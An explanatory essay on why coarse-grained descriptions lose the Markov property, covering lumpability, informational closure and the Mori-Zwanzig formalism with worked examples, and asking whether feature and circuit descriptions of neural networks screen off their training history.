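# Why Coarse-Grained Descriptions Acquire Memory, and Whether Descriptions of Neural Networks Do

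## What do the Markov property and coarse-graining mean?

A process has the Markov property when its present state determines the probabilities of what it does next, so knowing its past as well does not improve predictions. A complete description of a physical system, which lists the position and momentum of every particle, normally has this property. In practice, people almost always use much shorter descriptions. Engineers measure temperature and pressure, and a researcher studying the inside of an artificial neural network may list some thousands of recognisable patterns in place of billions of numbers. A shorter description can lose the Markov property even when the underlying system has it. The probabilities for the next reading then depend on earlier readings as well as the present one. Statistical physicists have studied this loss for decades, and it also matters for neural networks.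 Given the complete state of a training run, the record of the run is not needed to predict what happens next, but a list of the network's parts only summarises that state and may not be enough.

### The present state and the past

Board and card games show what a state has to contain. In snakes and ladders, the positions of the counters and whose turn it is determine the odds of every next position, so it makes no difference how a counter reached square 40. In blackjack, a player who looks only at the cards on the table does worse than one who also remembers which cards have already been dealt, since those cards cannot come up again. If the state also includes the list of cards left in the pack, remembering past cards no longer helps.

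Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the standard definition. Write sₜ for the state at time t, and read the vertical bar as "given". The process has the Markov property if

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₂, …) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

The definition covers deterministic systems, where every probability is 0 or 1, and fair coin flips, where even the present flip doesn't help predict the next. In Shalizi and Moore's example of a failure, a particle moves at constant velocity and an observer records only its position. Suppose the particle is now at 5 cm. If it was at 4 cm one second ago, it will be at 6 cm one second from now, and if it was at 6 cm, it will be at 4 cm. The present position alone doesn't determine which. If the observer records velocity as well as position, earlier positions don't improve the prediction.

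Philosophers have a more general term for this relation. X screens off Y from Z if, once one knows X, Y gives no further information about Z:

Pr(Z | X, Y) = Pr(Z | X).

The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's work on common causes. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* states the condition as Pr(Y and Z | X) = Pr(Y | X) × Pr(Z | X), which statisticians call conditional independence. Dividing both sides by Pr(Y | X) gives the formula above. The Markov property is the condition that the present state screens off the past from the future.

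Screening off is a claim about prediction, and it allows the past to influence the future. The cards a dealer has already drawn determine which cards remain, and they affect later draws only in that way. A player who knows which cards remain therefore doesn't need a record of the earlier draws to predict the next one.

### Merging states

Coarse-graining replaces a full state x with a summary z = f(x), where f is many-to-one, so several full states share one summary. Rounding a thermometer reading to the nearest degree is a coarse-graining, and so is reporting the pressure of a gas instead of the motion of its molecules. The function f sorts the full states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. Shalizi and Moore remark that coarse-graining does not generally preserve the Markov property.

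The smallest example is a system with three states that cycles 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 without end. Its present state determines the next one, so it has the Markov property. Now suppose an observer merges states 1 and 2 into one reading, A, and calls state 3 B. The record repeats the pattern A A B. An observer who knows only that the current reading is A can predict B next with a probability of one half, because in a long record half of the As stand for state 1 and half for state 2. If the observer also knows the previous reading, they can predict the next one with certainty.

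| Letter now | Letter before | State underneath | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | A |
| A | A | 2 | B |
| B | A | 3 | A |

When the current letter is A, the next is certain to be B if the previous letter was A, and cannot be B if the previous letter was B. The past helps only because an observer can work out from it which state inside A the system is in. The cycle is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from merging states. If an observer sees only the current letter, A leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next letter, equivalent to a fair coin toss, and B leaves none. A fills two thirds of the record, so the average uncertainty is two thirds of a bit per step, and knowing the previous letter removes all of it.

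One earlier letter is enough for the three-state cycle, but longer cycles need more. If a cycle has four states and the first three are merged, the record repeats A A A B, and predicting when B comes next takes the two letters before the current one. A cycle of n states with all but one merged needs n − 2 earlier letters. An extra measurement of the present can replace these letters. In the three-state cycle, a lamp that lit only in state 2 would be enough, much as a speedometer makes the moving particle's earlier positions unnecessary.

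Some mergers preserve the Markov property. Putting all three states under a single letter gives the record A A A A, which is perfectly predictable but uninformative, as Shalizi and Moore observe about doing the same to a physical system. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a more useful example, a computer that executes the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the condition of individual electrons in the transistors. The program is an enormous coarse-graining of the hardware, yet its variables follow rules of their own. Probability theorists have worked out the exact conditions on the groups that separate such cases from the three-state cycle.

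### Two kinds of past

"The past" can mean a reduced description's own earlier values, such as the earlier letters in the cycle. Many systems also respond to outside inputs, and "the past" can then mean the history of those inputs. For a magnet, the earlier values might be a series of magnetisation readings, and the input history would be the series of magnetic fields that an experimenter applied.

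A small change to the cycle shows that the description's own past and a log of inputs can give different information about the system's state. Suppose the system starts in state 1 and moves to the next state only when someone presses a button, at most once between readings. The first three readings are A, A, A. If nobody has pressed the button, the system is still in state 1. If someone has pressed it once, in either interval, the system is in state 2, and one more press will produce B. The readings are the same in both cases, so the description's own past can't distinguish them, but a log of button presses can. However, an observer who relies on the log will lose track of the system if the starting state is unknown or the button sometimes sticks, and can then locate it only when the next B appears in the readings.

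So a description's input history may help predict its future even when its own earlier values do not, and the reverse is also possible. Rosas and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model of a reduced process built on that process's own history and a model built on the history of the level below. The second model usually has more information.

### Networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input may encode an image or a passage of text, and the output may be the probability of each possible next word. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. A unit that applies this particular rule is called a rectified linear unit. The numbers that a layer produces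 for a given input are called its activations. Current language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which contains attention heads that move information between positions in a text and multi-layer perceptrons that transform the information at each position separately.

The weights are the multipliers in those sums, and a large language model has billions of them. Activations change with every input, but the weights are fixed after training. Together, the weights and the network's layout determine the output for each input. A researcher with a copy of the weights can therefore run the network on any text without knowing how training produced them.

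Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the outputs fall short on a small batch of examples, and the gradient g gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program moves the weights θ in the opposite direction: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ, bₜ), where bₜ is the batch and η, the learning rate, scales the step. A run repeats this many thousands of times. Most optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into steps, also keep stored variables. With momentum, the program keeps a running sum of past gradients, mₜ₊₁ = β mₜ + g, and uses m in place of g. A gradient's contribution to m halves every log 0.5 / log β steps, which is between six and seven steps for β = 0.9 and about 69 for β = 0.99. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives this half-life for such averages.

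A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to represent something, such as the colour blue or the intention to refuse a request. Researchers moved from single units to features because single units often respond strongly to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of a concept, and that raising or lowering it should change related behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term more loosely, counting any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature whether or not it means anything. They also complain that papers use the word for different quantities. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network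 trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, only a few of which may be active at once.

A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections among them, that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues define it as part of the graph of all the network's computations. Their examples include the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let a language model pick up patterns from its prompt. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a collection of test questions, and others trace how features combine to answer one particular question. The usual evidence for a circuit is that removing it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not rule out other explanations of the behaviour.

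### What screens off a network's training history

A network's training history consists of its initial weights, the data in the order shown and the settings used so far. This history affects present behaviour only through the current weights. Given those weights and an input, the computation runs in the same way whether the weights came from a month of training or from chance. The weights here must include everything the network stores for use at run time, such as the running averages that networks with batch normalisation keep from training.

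Further training depends on more than the current weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis open their survey with the claim that training a deep network is not memoryless. This is compatible with the Markov property, because they define training as having memory when the odds of the next update, given the current weights and the current batch, still depend on earlier events. Momentum gives training memory in this sense, since m depends on past gradients. The order of the data can too. Many runs show each example once, in random order, before repeating any, so the examples still to come depend on those already used, as in blackjack. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis note that if the state also includes the optimizer's stored variables, the sampler's position and random state, and any other stores, the update can be independent of history by construction.

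This enlarged state is the full training state, which consists of everything the next training step depends on: the weights, the optimizer's stored variables, the settings, and the position in the data and random-number streams. Given this state, the training history provides no further information about later training. Small hardware differences between runs do not violate the Markov property, which concerns probabilities and allows for noise, provided that the noise does not itself depend on the past. The effect of data order does not violate it either. Training on batch P and then batch Q can produce different weights than training on Q and then P, an effect that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list as a kind of memory, but the weights are part of the state.

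A network's current behaviour is a many-to-one function of its weights, and networks that behave identically can respond differently to training. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than its current state?*, stress that the current loss does not determine how well a network will go on to learn. They also use the well-known fact that multiplying a rectified linear unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but alters its response to training. Take a single unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, whose output for a positive input x is awx. For a given error, a small step of gradient descent changes that output in proportion to a² + w². With w = 1 and a = 1, the sum is 2. With w = 2 and a = 0.5, the output is the same but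 the sum is 4.25, so the second unit's output changes more than twice as much in one step.

### Two clocks

A network has a history over the steps of training, and also over its layers within a single use, from input to output. Joshi and colleagues write the activations of each layer as a function of the activations of the layer before. Given all the activations at layer 10, those at layers 1 to 9 therefore add nothing to the prediction of layer 11 or of the output. The full state at a layer is the set of its activations at every position in the text. Recording layer 10 at a single word gives a reduced description, since attention heads in later layers also draw on the other words.

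A list of the features active at one layer is a reduced description on the layer clock. Its past is the earlier layers, and including information from them might improve the description. A list of the features a network has acquired by some point in training is a reduced description on the training clock, and its past is the earlier lists or the training history. A result about one clock does not carry over to the other. Questions about what a network learned, and in what order, are about the training clock.

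On that clock a feature list is nearly, but not exactly, a function of the weights, z = f(θ). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's random starting point. In one case, with a dictionary of 131,000 patterns and a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. This disagreement may matter less than the figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the signal, and that the others fall within regions of activation space that do repeat. Still, f has to include the extraction method, the texts it ran on and its random seed before one can treat the list as a coarse-graining of the weights.

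With all of these fixed, the weights screen off the training history from everything the network does at present, and the full training state screens it off from everything the network will learn later. In the three-state cycle, the state also screened off the past, but the letter A, which is a function of the state, did not. Two networks with the same list of features may have different weights, just as two As may stand for different states, so a record of how each was trained might help tell them apart. Does a list of features or circuits screen off the training history as the weights do, or does it fail to, like the letter A?

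## When does a coarse-grained process stay Markovian?

The letter A in the three-state cycle does not screen off the past because it stands for two states with different futures. Probability theorists have an exact test for this defect in Markov chains, which are systems that move step by step among a list of states with fixed probabilities. A chain's transition matrix lists these probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, so every row adds up to 1. Mathematicians use the word "lumping" for coarse-graining a chain, and they call the chain lumpable if the record of groups is also a Markov chain. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) lists other names for lumping, including aggregation, projection and bisimulation.

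### Strong lumpability

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who coined the term lumpability, found the condition. Write p(x′ | x) for the probability of moving from state x to state x′, and add up these probabilities over all the states x′ in a group G:

p(G | x) = Σ p(x′ | x), summed over x′ in G.

The chain is lumpable if and only if, for every group G, all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into G. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the theorem and applies it to Kemeny and Snell's own example, the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" gives a Markov chain, because rain and snow are equally likely to be followed by nice weather. They may still differ in how likely they are to be followed by rain.

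A chain that fails the test shows how memory appears. It has three states and this transition matrix:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An observer reads A when the chain is in state 1 or 2, and B when it is in state 3. The probability of moving to B is 0.2 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 2, so the chain is not lumpable into these groups.

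State 3 always leads to state 1, so if the record reads B and then A, the chain must be in state 1, and the chance of B next is 0.20. From state 1, the chain stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 or moves to state 2 with probability 0.2, and either gives another A. After a second A, the chain is therefore in state 1 with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and in state 2 with probability 0.25, so the chance of B next is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. The chance is 0.329 after a third A and 0.338 after a fourth, and with further As it approaches 0.344 without reaching it. An observer who sees only a single A from the middle of a long record should put the chance at 13/45, or about 0.289.

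Changing the second row to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives both states in A the same exit probability. The probability that B comes next is 0.20 after the first A following a B, and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20 after the second. The record is now a Markov chain, in which A leads to B with probability 0.2 and B always leads to A. Earlier readings still carry information about which state inside A the chain is in, since state 2 is impossible at the first A after a B and has probability 0.25 at the second, but that information no longer helps predict the next reading.

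*Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (Geiger, Petrov and colleagues, 2013) gives a matrix form of the test that is easier to run on larger chains. Let V be a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each group, containing a 1 where the state belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. If P is the transition matrix, each entry of PV is the total probability of moving from a given state into a given group. A chain is lumpable when states in the same group have identical rows in PV. For the original chain, the rows are (0.8, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 0). The first two states share a group but their rows differ, so the chain is not lumpable.

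### Weak lumpability

The Kemeny-Snell condition guarantees strong lumpability, which means the record is Markovian with the same transition probabilities for every distribution of the initial state. A chain is weakly lumpable if the record is Markovian for at least one such distribution.

Rosas and colleagues give a four-state chain that fails the Kemeny-Snell condition but can still produce a Markovian record. The chain can be pictured as a row of fair coin tosses with sides A and B, where the state consists of the current letter and the next one. At each step the next letter becomes the current one, and a fresh toss supplies a new next letter. The observer sees only the current letter. The Kemeny-Snell condition fails because one state that shows A always leads to A, while the other always leads to B. Yet if the chain starts with all four states equally likely, the record is a sequence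 of independent fair tosses, which is Markovian. If the chain instead starts in the state "A now, B next", the second letter must be B, so the probabilities in the record depend on how the chain starts.

Rosas and colleagues explain that predicting the next reading from the record takes two steps: inferring the present state from the record, then the next reading from that state. In a strongly lumpable chain, the record may improve the guess about the state, but a better guess doesn't improve the prediction. In the coin chain, a better guess would greatly improve the prediction, but the record never provides one. Both chains are examples of *weak lumping*. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) describes strong lumping and exact lumping as the two extremes of this family. In an exact lumping, such as the coin chain, if the chain starts in its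 stationary distribution (the odds that its moves leave unchanged), the relative odds of the states within each group stay the same whatever the record has been.

The original three-state chain is not even weakly lumpable into A and B. Whatever the starting distribution, every visit to B sends the chain back to state 1. From there the chance of moving to B is 0.20, but if the chain stays in A for one more step, the chance rises to 0.30.

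One way to test a description for memory is to check whether its past values improve predictions. Under weak lumpability, this test can find no memory even when the description omits information that would help predict its next value. In the coin chain, past letters don't improve predictions at all, yet the present letter contains none of the information that the full state has about the next letter.

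### How rare lumpable chains are

Rosas and colleagues point out that when two states of a three-state chain are merged, six free numbers determine the transition matrix and lumpability imposes one equation on them. Numbers picked at random will almost surely violate it. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) reports a general result that Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux proved in *Markov property for a function of a Markov chain* (2005). Lumpable chains are nowhere dense among all chains, meaning that every region in the space of transition matrices, however small, contains a smaller region with no lumpable chain in it. The same holds for chains whose coarse-grained record has a longer but finite memory.

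The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't measure how far a typical chain departs from equality. If the second row of the three-state chain were (0.49, 0.3, 0.21), the chance of B would be 0.20 just after a B and 0.2025 one step later, and it could never exceed 0.21. Strictly speaking, the record would have endless memory, but an observer would need a very long record to notice it.

Engineers who want a smaller model of a large chain therefore look for the grouping that comes closest to being Markovian. Geiger and colleagues measure closeness by an upper bound on the number of bits per step needed to correct the reduced model, and they merge states greedily because there are far too many possible groupings to search. Closeness alone would allow putting every state in one group. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (Blöchl, Amjad and Geiger, 2018) uses a measure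 that balances closeness against preserving the original chain's dependence over time.

### Longer memory and the entropy tests

In a k-th order Markov chain, the next value depends only on the last k values, including the present one. An ordinary Markov chain has order 1, and the repeating record A A B produced by the cycle has order 2. A chain is strongly k-lumpable if its coarse-grained record is a k-th order Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. It is weakly k-lumpable if the record has order k when the chain starts from its stationary distribution.

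Geiger and Temmel found a test for this that uses entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Write H(U | V) for the uncertainty about U that remains once one knows V, X for the full state and Y for the reading. For a chain with finitely many states that starts from its stationary distribution, can reach every state from every other and has no fixed rhythm, strong k-lumpability is equivalent to

H(Yₖ | Y₀, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁) = H(Yₖ | X₀, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁).

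The left side is the uncertainty about the next reading for an observer who has the last k readings. The right side is the uncertainty for an observer who has the same readings and also saw the full state at the earliest of those moments. If seeing that state doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the record has order k for every start. Weak k-lumpability requires only that the left side equal the uncertainty that remains given the entire past of the record.

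The original three-state chain fails at k = 1, since the present reading leaves 0.673 bits of uncertainty about the next one and the full state leaves 0.603. At k = 2 the two sides are 0.664 and 0.656. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (Geiger and Wu, 2016) uses this difference to measure how far a chain is from k-lumpability, and shows that it never grows with k and tends to zero. In this chain it falls from 0.070 bits at k = 1 to under 0.008 at k = 2. It is not exactly zero at any finite k, because the chance of B keeps changing with each further A, but a short memory loses very little in practice. The entire past of the record leaves 0.663 bits of uncertainty, which improves on the last two readings by less than a thousandth of a bit.

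This convergence shows that a short stretch of the record predicts nearly as well as all of it. But knowing the full present state leaves only 0.603 bits of uncertainty, so the record's past recovers only about a seventh of the information the grouping lost.

### Informational closure

The remaining gap of 0.060 bits is the subject of a different condition. Mutual information, I(U; V), is the number of bits by which knowing U reduces the uncertainty about V, and I(U; V | W) is the same quantity for someone who already knows W. Rosas and colleagues call a coarse-grained process Z informationally closed with respect to the full process X if

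I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0,

where each past includes the present and the future may be any number of steps long. Someone who has the whole record Z gains nothing for predicting Z from the whole history of the full state. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses the same condition to define an emergent level of description, on the reasoning that all the relevant information has then moved up to that level.

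Informational closure differs from the Markov property because its formula allows prediction from the coarse level's own past. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c, d, and an observer reads A in a and b and B in c and d. The record repeats A A B B. The present letter alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next, so the record is not an ordinary Markov chain. With the previous letter as well, the observer can predict the next with certainty. Knowing the full state would not improve the prediction, so the process is informationally closed. The coin chain, by contrast, has a Markovian record but is not informationally closed.

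A closed description meets a stricter standard than informational closure, because its present values alone must predict its future as well as the full state does. Strong lumpability guarantees this for the class of chains that Geiger and Temmel consider. Rosas and colleagues prove that a strongly lumpable chain gives an informationally closed record, and that only a strongly lumpable chain can give a record that is both informationally closed and Markovian.

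### Causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure by comparing predictive models. They group all possible pasts of the record into classes, called causal states, so that two pasts share a class when they give the same odds for future readings. They then group the pasts of the full state by the odds those pasts give for the same future readings. The coarse process is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one, so that every distinction in the full state that affects future readings is also visible in the record.

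Rosas and colleagues' first theorem is that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent. Matching the amount of information is enough to match the classes, because the classes of full pasts form the coarsest summary that keeps all the information about future readings. Merging any two classes loses some of that information, so a record that predicts as well as the full history must preserve every distinction between them. Rosas and colleagues qualify the word "causal" because the classes are guaranteed to show what would happen under an intervention only if X includes every relevant variable. Otherwise the classes describe the best available predictions.

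Computational closure holds when merging causal states of the full process gives the causal states of the record. The full process's causal states group full pasts by the odds they give for the future of the full state. Under computational closure, a simplified version of the detailed model is also the correct model of the coarse level. By the second theorem, informational closure implies computational closure for any summary that is a function of the present state. The converse is false, as the coin chain shows. Its record consists of independent tosses, so it has a single causal state, which results from merging all the causal states of the full process. The chain is therefore computationally closed, but it is not informationally closed, because the full state predicts the next letter with certainty and the record's past does not help predict it.

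The third theorem applies lumpability to the causal states of the full process, which always form a Markov chain even if the process itself has memory. Strong lumpability of these states corresponds to informational closure, and weak lumpability corresponds to computational closure. This explains how the four-state cycle can be closed although it is not strongly lumpable into A and B. The record's causal states are its four possible two-letter endings, AA, AB, BB and BA. Each ending corresponds to one state of the cycle, so the lumping merges no causal states.

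Even a constant or a variable of pure noise is closed in all these senses. Rosas and colleagues propose comparing closed descriptions by their causal states. A constant and pure noise each have only one causal state, so they involve no real dynamics.

### When the coarse past can make good the loss

Merging states can thus have three outcomes. The current coarse state may predict the next reading as well as the original state does, the coarse history may be needed to predict it that well, or even the coarse history may predict it less well. The table gives the average uncertainty about the next reading, in bits, for five chains.

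| Chain | Given the present reading | Given the whole record | Given the full present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, equal exits | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Four-state cycle read as A A B B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three states, unequal exits | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.603 |
| Geiger and Temmel's four-state chain | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.552 |
| Coin chain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**The current coarse state is enough** to predict the next one in the three-state chain with equal exits, and also in the Ehrenfest model of a gas, a much larger system that Rosas and colleagues analyse. The model has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step it picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, the number falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and otherwise stays the same. With 40 molecules, about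 848 million arrangements put 30 of them in the first chamber, and all of these arrangements give the same three probabilities. An observer who tracks only the count, which has 41 possible values, can predict future counts as well as one who tracks the full description, which has over a trillion states.

The equality is exact here because of a symmetry: swapping two molecules doesn't change the rules. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* derives a general condition of this type, using the symmetries of a Markov chain to find groups of states that can be merged while the process stays Markovian. Such results depend on how much symmetry one assumes. Rosas and colleagues also find that the energy of a model magnet is closed, but they assume that rearranging its spins, the tiny magnets that make it up, never changes the energy. That isn't true of magnets whose spins interact only with their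 neighbours. In simulations of refugee movements, under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is enough to predict later numbers, so modellers don't need to simulate each person.

**The coarse past recovers the lost information** in the four-state cycle. Two consecutive letters identify the full state, so one earlier letter reduces the uncertainty from one bit to none. Geiger and Temmel give a sufficient condition for chains with some randomness. If the starting group and the next k − 1 readings always determine a single path through the states, the observer knows the full state by the end of the run, and the chain is strongly k-lumpable. This condition holds only if many transitions are impossible. If the chain can jump from any state to any other, different paths can produce the same record, and Geiger and Temmel prove that any record that merges states then loses information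 about the path at a steady rate. This loss doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, because the record only needs to identify the part of the state that affects future readings.

**Even the coarse past is not enough** in the other three chains. Geiger and Temmel's four-state chain has a short, exact memory. Its states 1 and 2 are recorded as A, and states 3 and 4 as B. The chain never moves to B from state 1, but does so half the time from state 2. When the record reads B and then A, the chain is in state 1 with probability 0.8, so the chance of B next is 0.1. After two As in a row, the probability of state 1 is 0.6 however many As came before, and the chance of B is 0.2. The last two readings therefore predict the next one as well as the whole record does, and the chain is strongly 2-lumpable. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is still not informationally closed, with a shortfall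 of 0.18 bits per step. So showing that a description needs only a short memory doesn't show that this memory recovers what the description left out.

In the coin chain, the record's past letters don't help predict the next one. A log of the tosses, which is a history of inputs, would provide the missing information, because each toss enters the state one step before its letter appears.

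## How does leaving out variables create memory?

The lumpability test shows whether a merged chain is still Markovian, but not how far back its memory goes or how much each earlier value matters. For quantities that change continuously, physicists answer both questions with the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which removes unwanted variables from a system's equations while accounting exactly for their effects. With two variables, the calculation takes a few lines.

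### Removing one variable by hand

Take the system

x′ = −x + y
y′ = −cy + 0.5x,

where a prime means the rate of change and c is a positive constant. The present values of x and y determine all their future values. Left to itself, x would shrink to about 37% of its value in one unit of time, and y would do the same in 1/c units. Each also pushes the other upwards.

Suppose an observer records only x. To remove y, note that the rate of change of e^(ct)y is e^(ct)(y′ + cy), which equals 0.5e^(ct)x by the second equation. Adding this up from time 0 to time t and dividing by e^(ct) gives

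y(t) = e^(−ct) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ 0.5 e^(−c(t−s)) x(s) ds.

Putting this into the equation for x gives

x′(t) = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ 0.5 e^(−c(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−ct) y(0).

An integral over the past of x has replaced y, except for y's starting value. The function 0.5e^(−c(t−s)) is the memory kernel, which gives how strongly the value of x at an earlier time s affects its rate of change at time t. At time s, x raised y by a small amount. That amount decayed at rate c, and what remains at time t contributes to the rate of change of x. The original pair of equations has no memory, and the integral appears only because y was eliminated.

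### Short memory and long memory

The constant c sets how long the memory lasts. With c = 10, the kernel falls to 37% of its starting strength in 0.1 time units, and x changes by less than a tenth in that time. The x(s) in the integral is therefore nearly equal to x(t) wherever the kernel is large enough to matter. Replacing x(s) with x(t) reduces the integral to x(t) times the area under the kernel, 0.5/c = 0.05, and the equation becomes x′ = −0.95x, which has no memory. If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, the exact value of x at time 1 is 0.3864, and the memoryless equation gives 0.3867. Ignoring y gives 0.3679.

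With c = 0.1, the kernel takes 10 time units to fall to 37%, and x changes a great deal in that time. From the same start, x falls to 0.45 at about time 1.65 and then climbs. It passes through 0.50 twice, falling at a rate of 0.18 at about time 1 and rising at a rate of 0.10 at about time 2.5. No equation that contains only the present value of x can produce both rates. They differ because y grows from 0.32 to 0.60 between the two times, which someone who has only the record of x can work out from its earlier values.

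The table compares the long-run rate at which x grows or shrinks with the rates that two memoryless equations give.

| | c = 10 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the kernel to fall to 37% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Area under the kernel | 0.05 | 5 |
| Long-run rate, exact | −0.945 | +0.288 |
| Long-run rate, ignoring the integral | −1 | −1 |
| Long-run rate, replacing x(s) with x(t) | −0.95 | +4 |

For c = 0.1, one shortcut makes x die away and the other makes it grow about fourteen times too fast. In the favourable case, which physicists call a separation of time scales, the influence of the missing variables' past fades much faster than the kept variable changes. The relative speed matters, so a memory of 10 time units would do little harm if x took a thousand units to change. When the separation is good but imperfect, a small correction can improve the approximation. For c = 10, accounting for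 x having been slightly larger a moment ago changes the rate from −0.95 to −0.9453, compared with an exact value of −0.9448.

The last term, e^(−ct)y(0), depends on the initial value of y, which the observer never saw. With c = 10, the term falls below 1% of its initial size after half a time unit. With c = 0.1, it still has 37% of its initial size after 10 units. An observer who starts recording x therefore has to wait for this term to fade before the record alone is enough to predict x, and the wait is as long as the memory. If c were zero, neither the kernel nor this term would ever fade. Lasting memory of this kind also occurs in magnets and other materials with hysteresis.

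### The general identity

Robert Zwanzig introduced the method in a 1961 paper on memory effects in irreversible thermodynamics, and Hazime Mori published a linear version in a 1965 paper on transport and Brownian motion. Both wanted equations for a few measurable quantities of a system with very many molecules. Their result is called the generalised Langevin equation because it extends Paul Langevin's equation for a grain jostled by a liquid, which includes friction and a random force but no memory.

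The identity needs four symbols. A is the kept quantity, written as a function of the full state. The operator L turns any function of the state into its rate of change, so in the system above Lx = −x + y and Ly = −cy + 0.5x. The operator e^(tL) turns a function into its value a time t later. The projector P replaces a function of the full state with a function of the kept variables alone, and Q = 1 − P gives whatever P removes. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, write the identity as

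d/dt e^(tL)A = e^(tL)PLA + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) QLA ds + e^(tQL)QLA.

The derivation begins by splitting the rate of change LA into PLA and QLA. PLA depends only on the kept variables, so e^(tL)PLA is the instantaneous part, which the present values determine. The remainder, e^(tL)QLA, still depends on the hidden variables. A general rule for operators, the Dyson identity, divides this remainder in two:

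e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) ds.

Here e^(tQL) describes an artificial motion called the orthogonal dynamics, in which Q removes at every instant whatever a function of the kept variables could account for. The integral is the memory term, which adds up the effects that pass from the kept variables into the hidden ones and return later. The term e^(tQL)QLA depends on the hidden variables' initial values. Physicists usually treat it as noise, although in a deterministic system its only randomness comes from not knowing the system's initial state.

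The identity reproduces the equation found by hand for the two-variable system when P sets y to zero. PLx is −x, the instantaneous part, and QLx is y. Since QLy = −cy, the orthogonal dynamics turns y into e^(−cs)y after a time s. Applying L to this and then setting y to zero gives 0.5e^(−cs)x, the kernel acting on x. The noise term is e^(−ct)y(0).

For larger linear systems, Wang and colleagues give the kernel as K(s) = A₁₂ e^(sA₂₂) A₂₁. The matrix A₂₁ describes how the kept variables affect the hidden ones, A₂₂ how the hidden variables affect each other, and A₁₂ how the hidden variables affect the kept ones. Influence therefore passes from the kept variables to the hidden ones and back, which Lin, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven learning for the Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, call an "echo". Wang and colleagues simulated a vibrating surface with 1,922 variables and removed one quarter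 of the surface from the equations. The reduced equation closely reproduced the motion of the other three quarters, as expected for an exact identity, but they used the hidden quarter's equations to calculate the kernel. They point out that the identity does not yet give a model of the kept variables alone, because it still contains the hidden variables' equations and starting values.

### Which variables, and which projector

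The formalism works for any choice of kept variables but does not specify which variables to keep or which projector P to use. Mori's projector replaces a function with the best linear prediction of it from the kept variables. Zwanzig's projector replaces it with its average over all full states that share the same kept values. Both projectors require a probability distribution over the full states, usually the system's equilibrium distribution. Lin and colleagues explain that Mori's choice gives a linear equation, while Zwanzig's can give a nonlinear instantaneous part and a nonlinear kernel.

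The choice can change how much memory the equation appears to have. In the two-variable system, suppose that P replaces y with a guess, ax, instead of with zero. The kernel becomes

(0.5 + a − ca − a²) e^(−(c+a)s).

With c = 0.1 and a = 1.288, the factor in front is zero. The memory integral disappears and leaves

x′(t) = 0.288x(t) + e^(−1.388t) (y(0) − 1.288x(0)).

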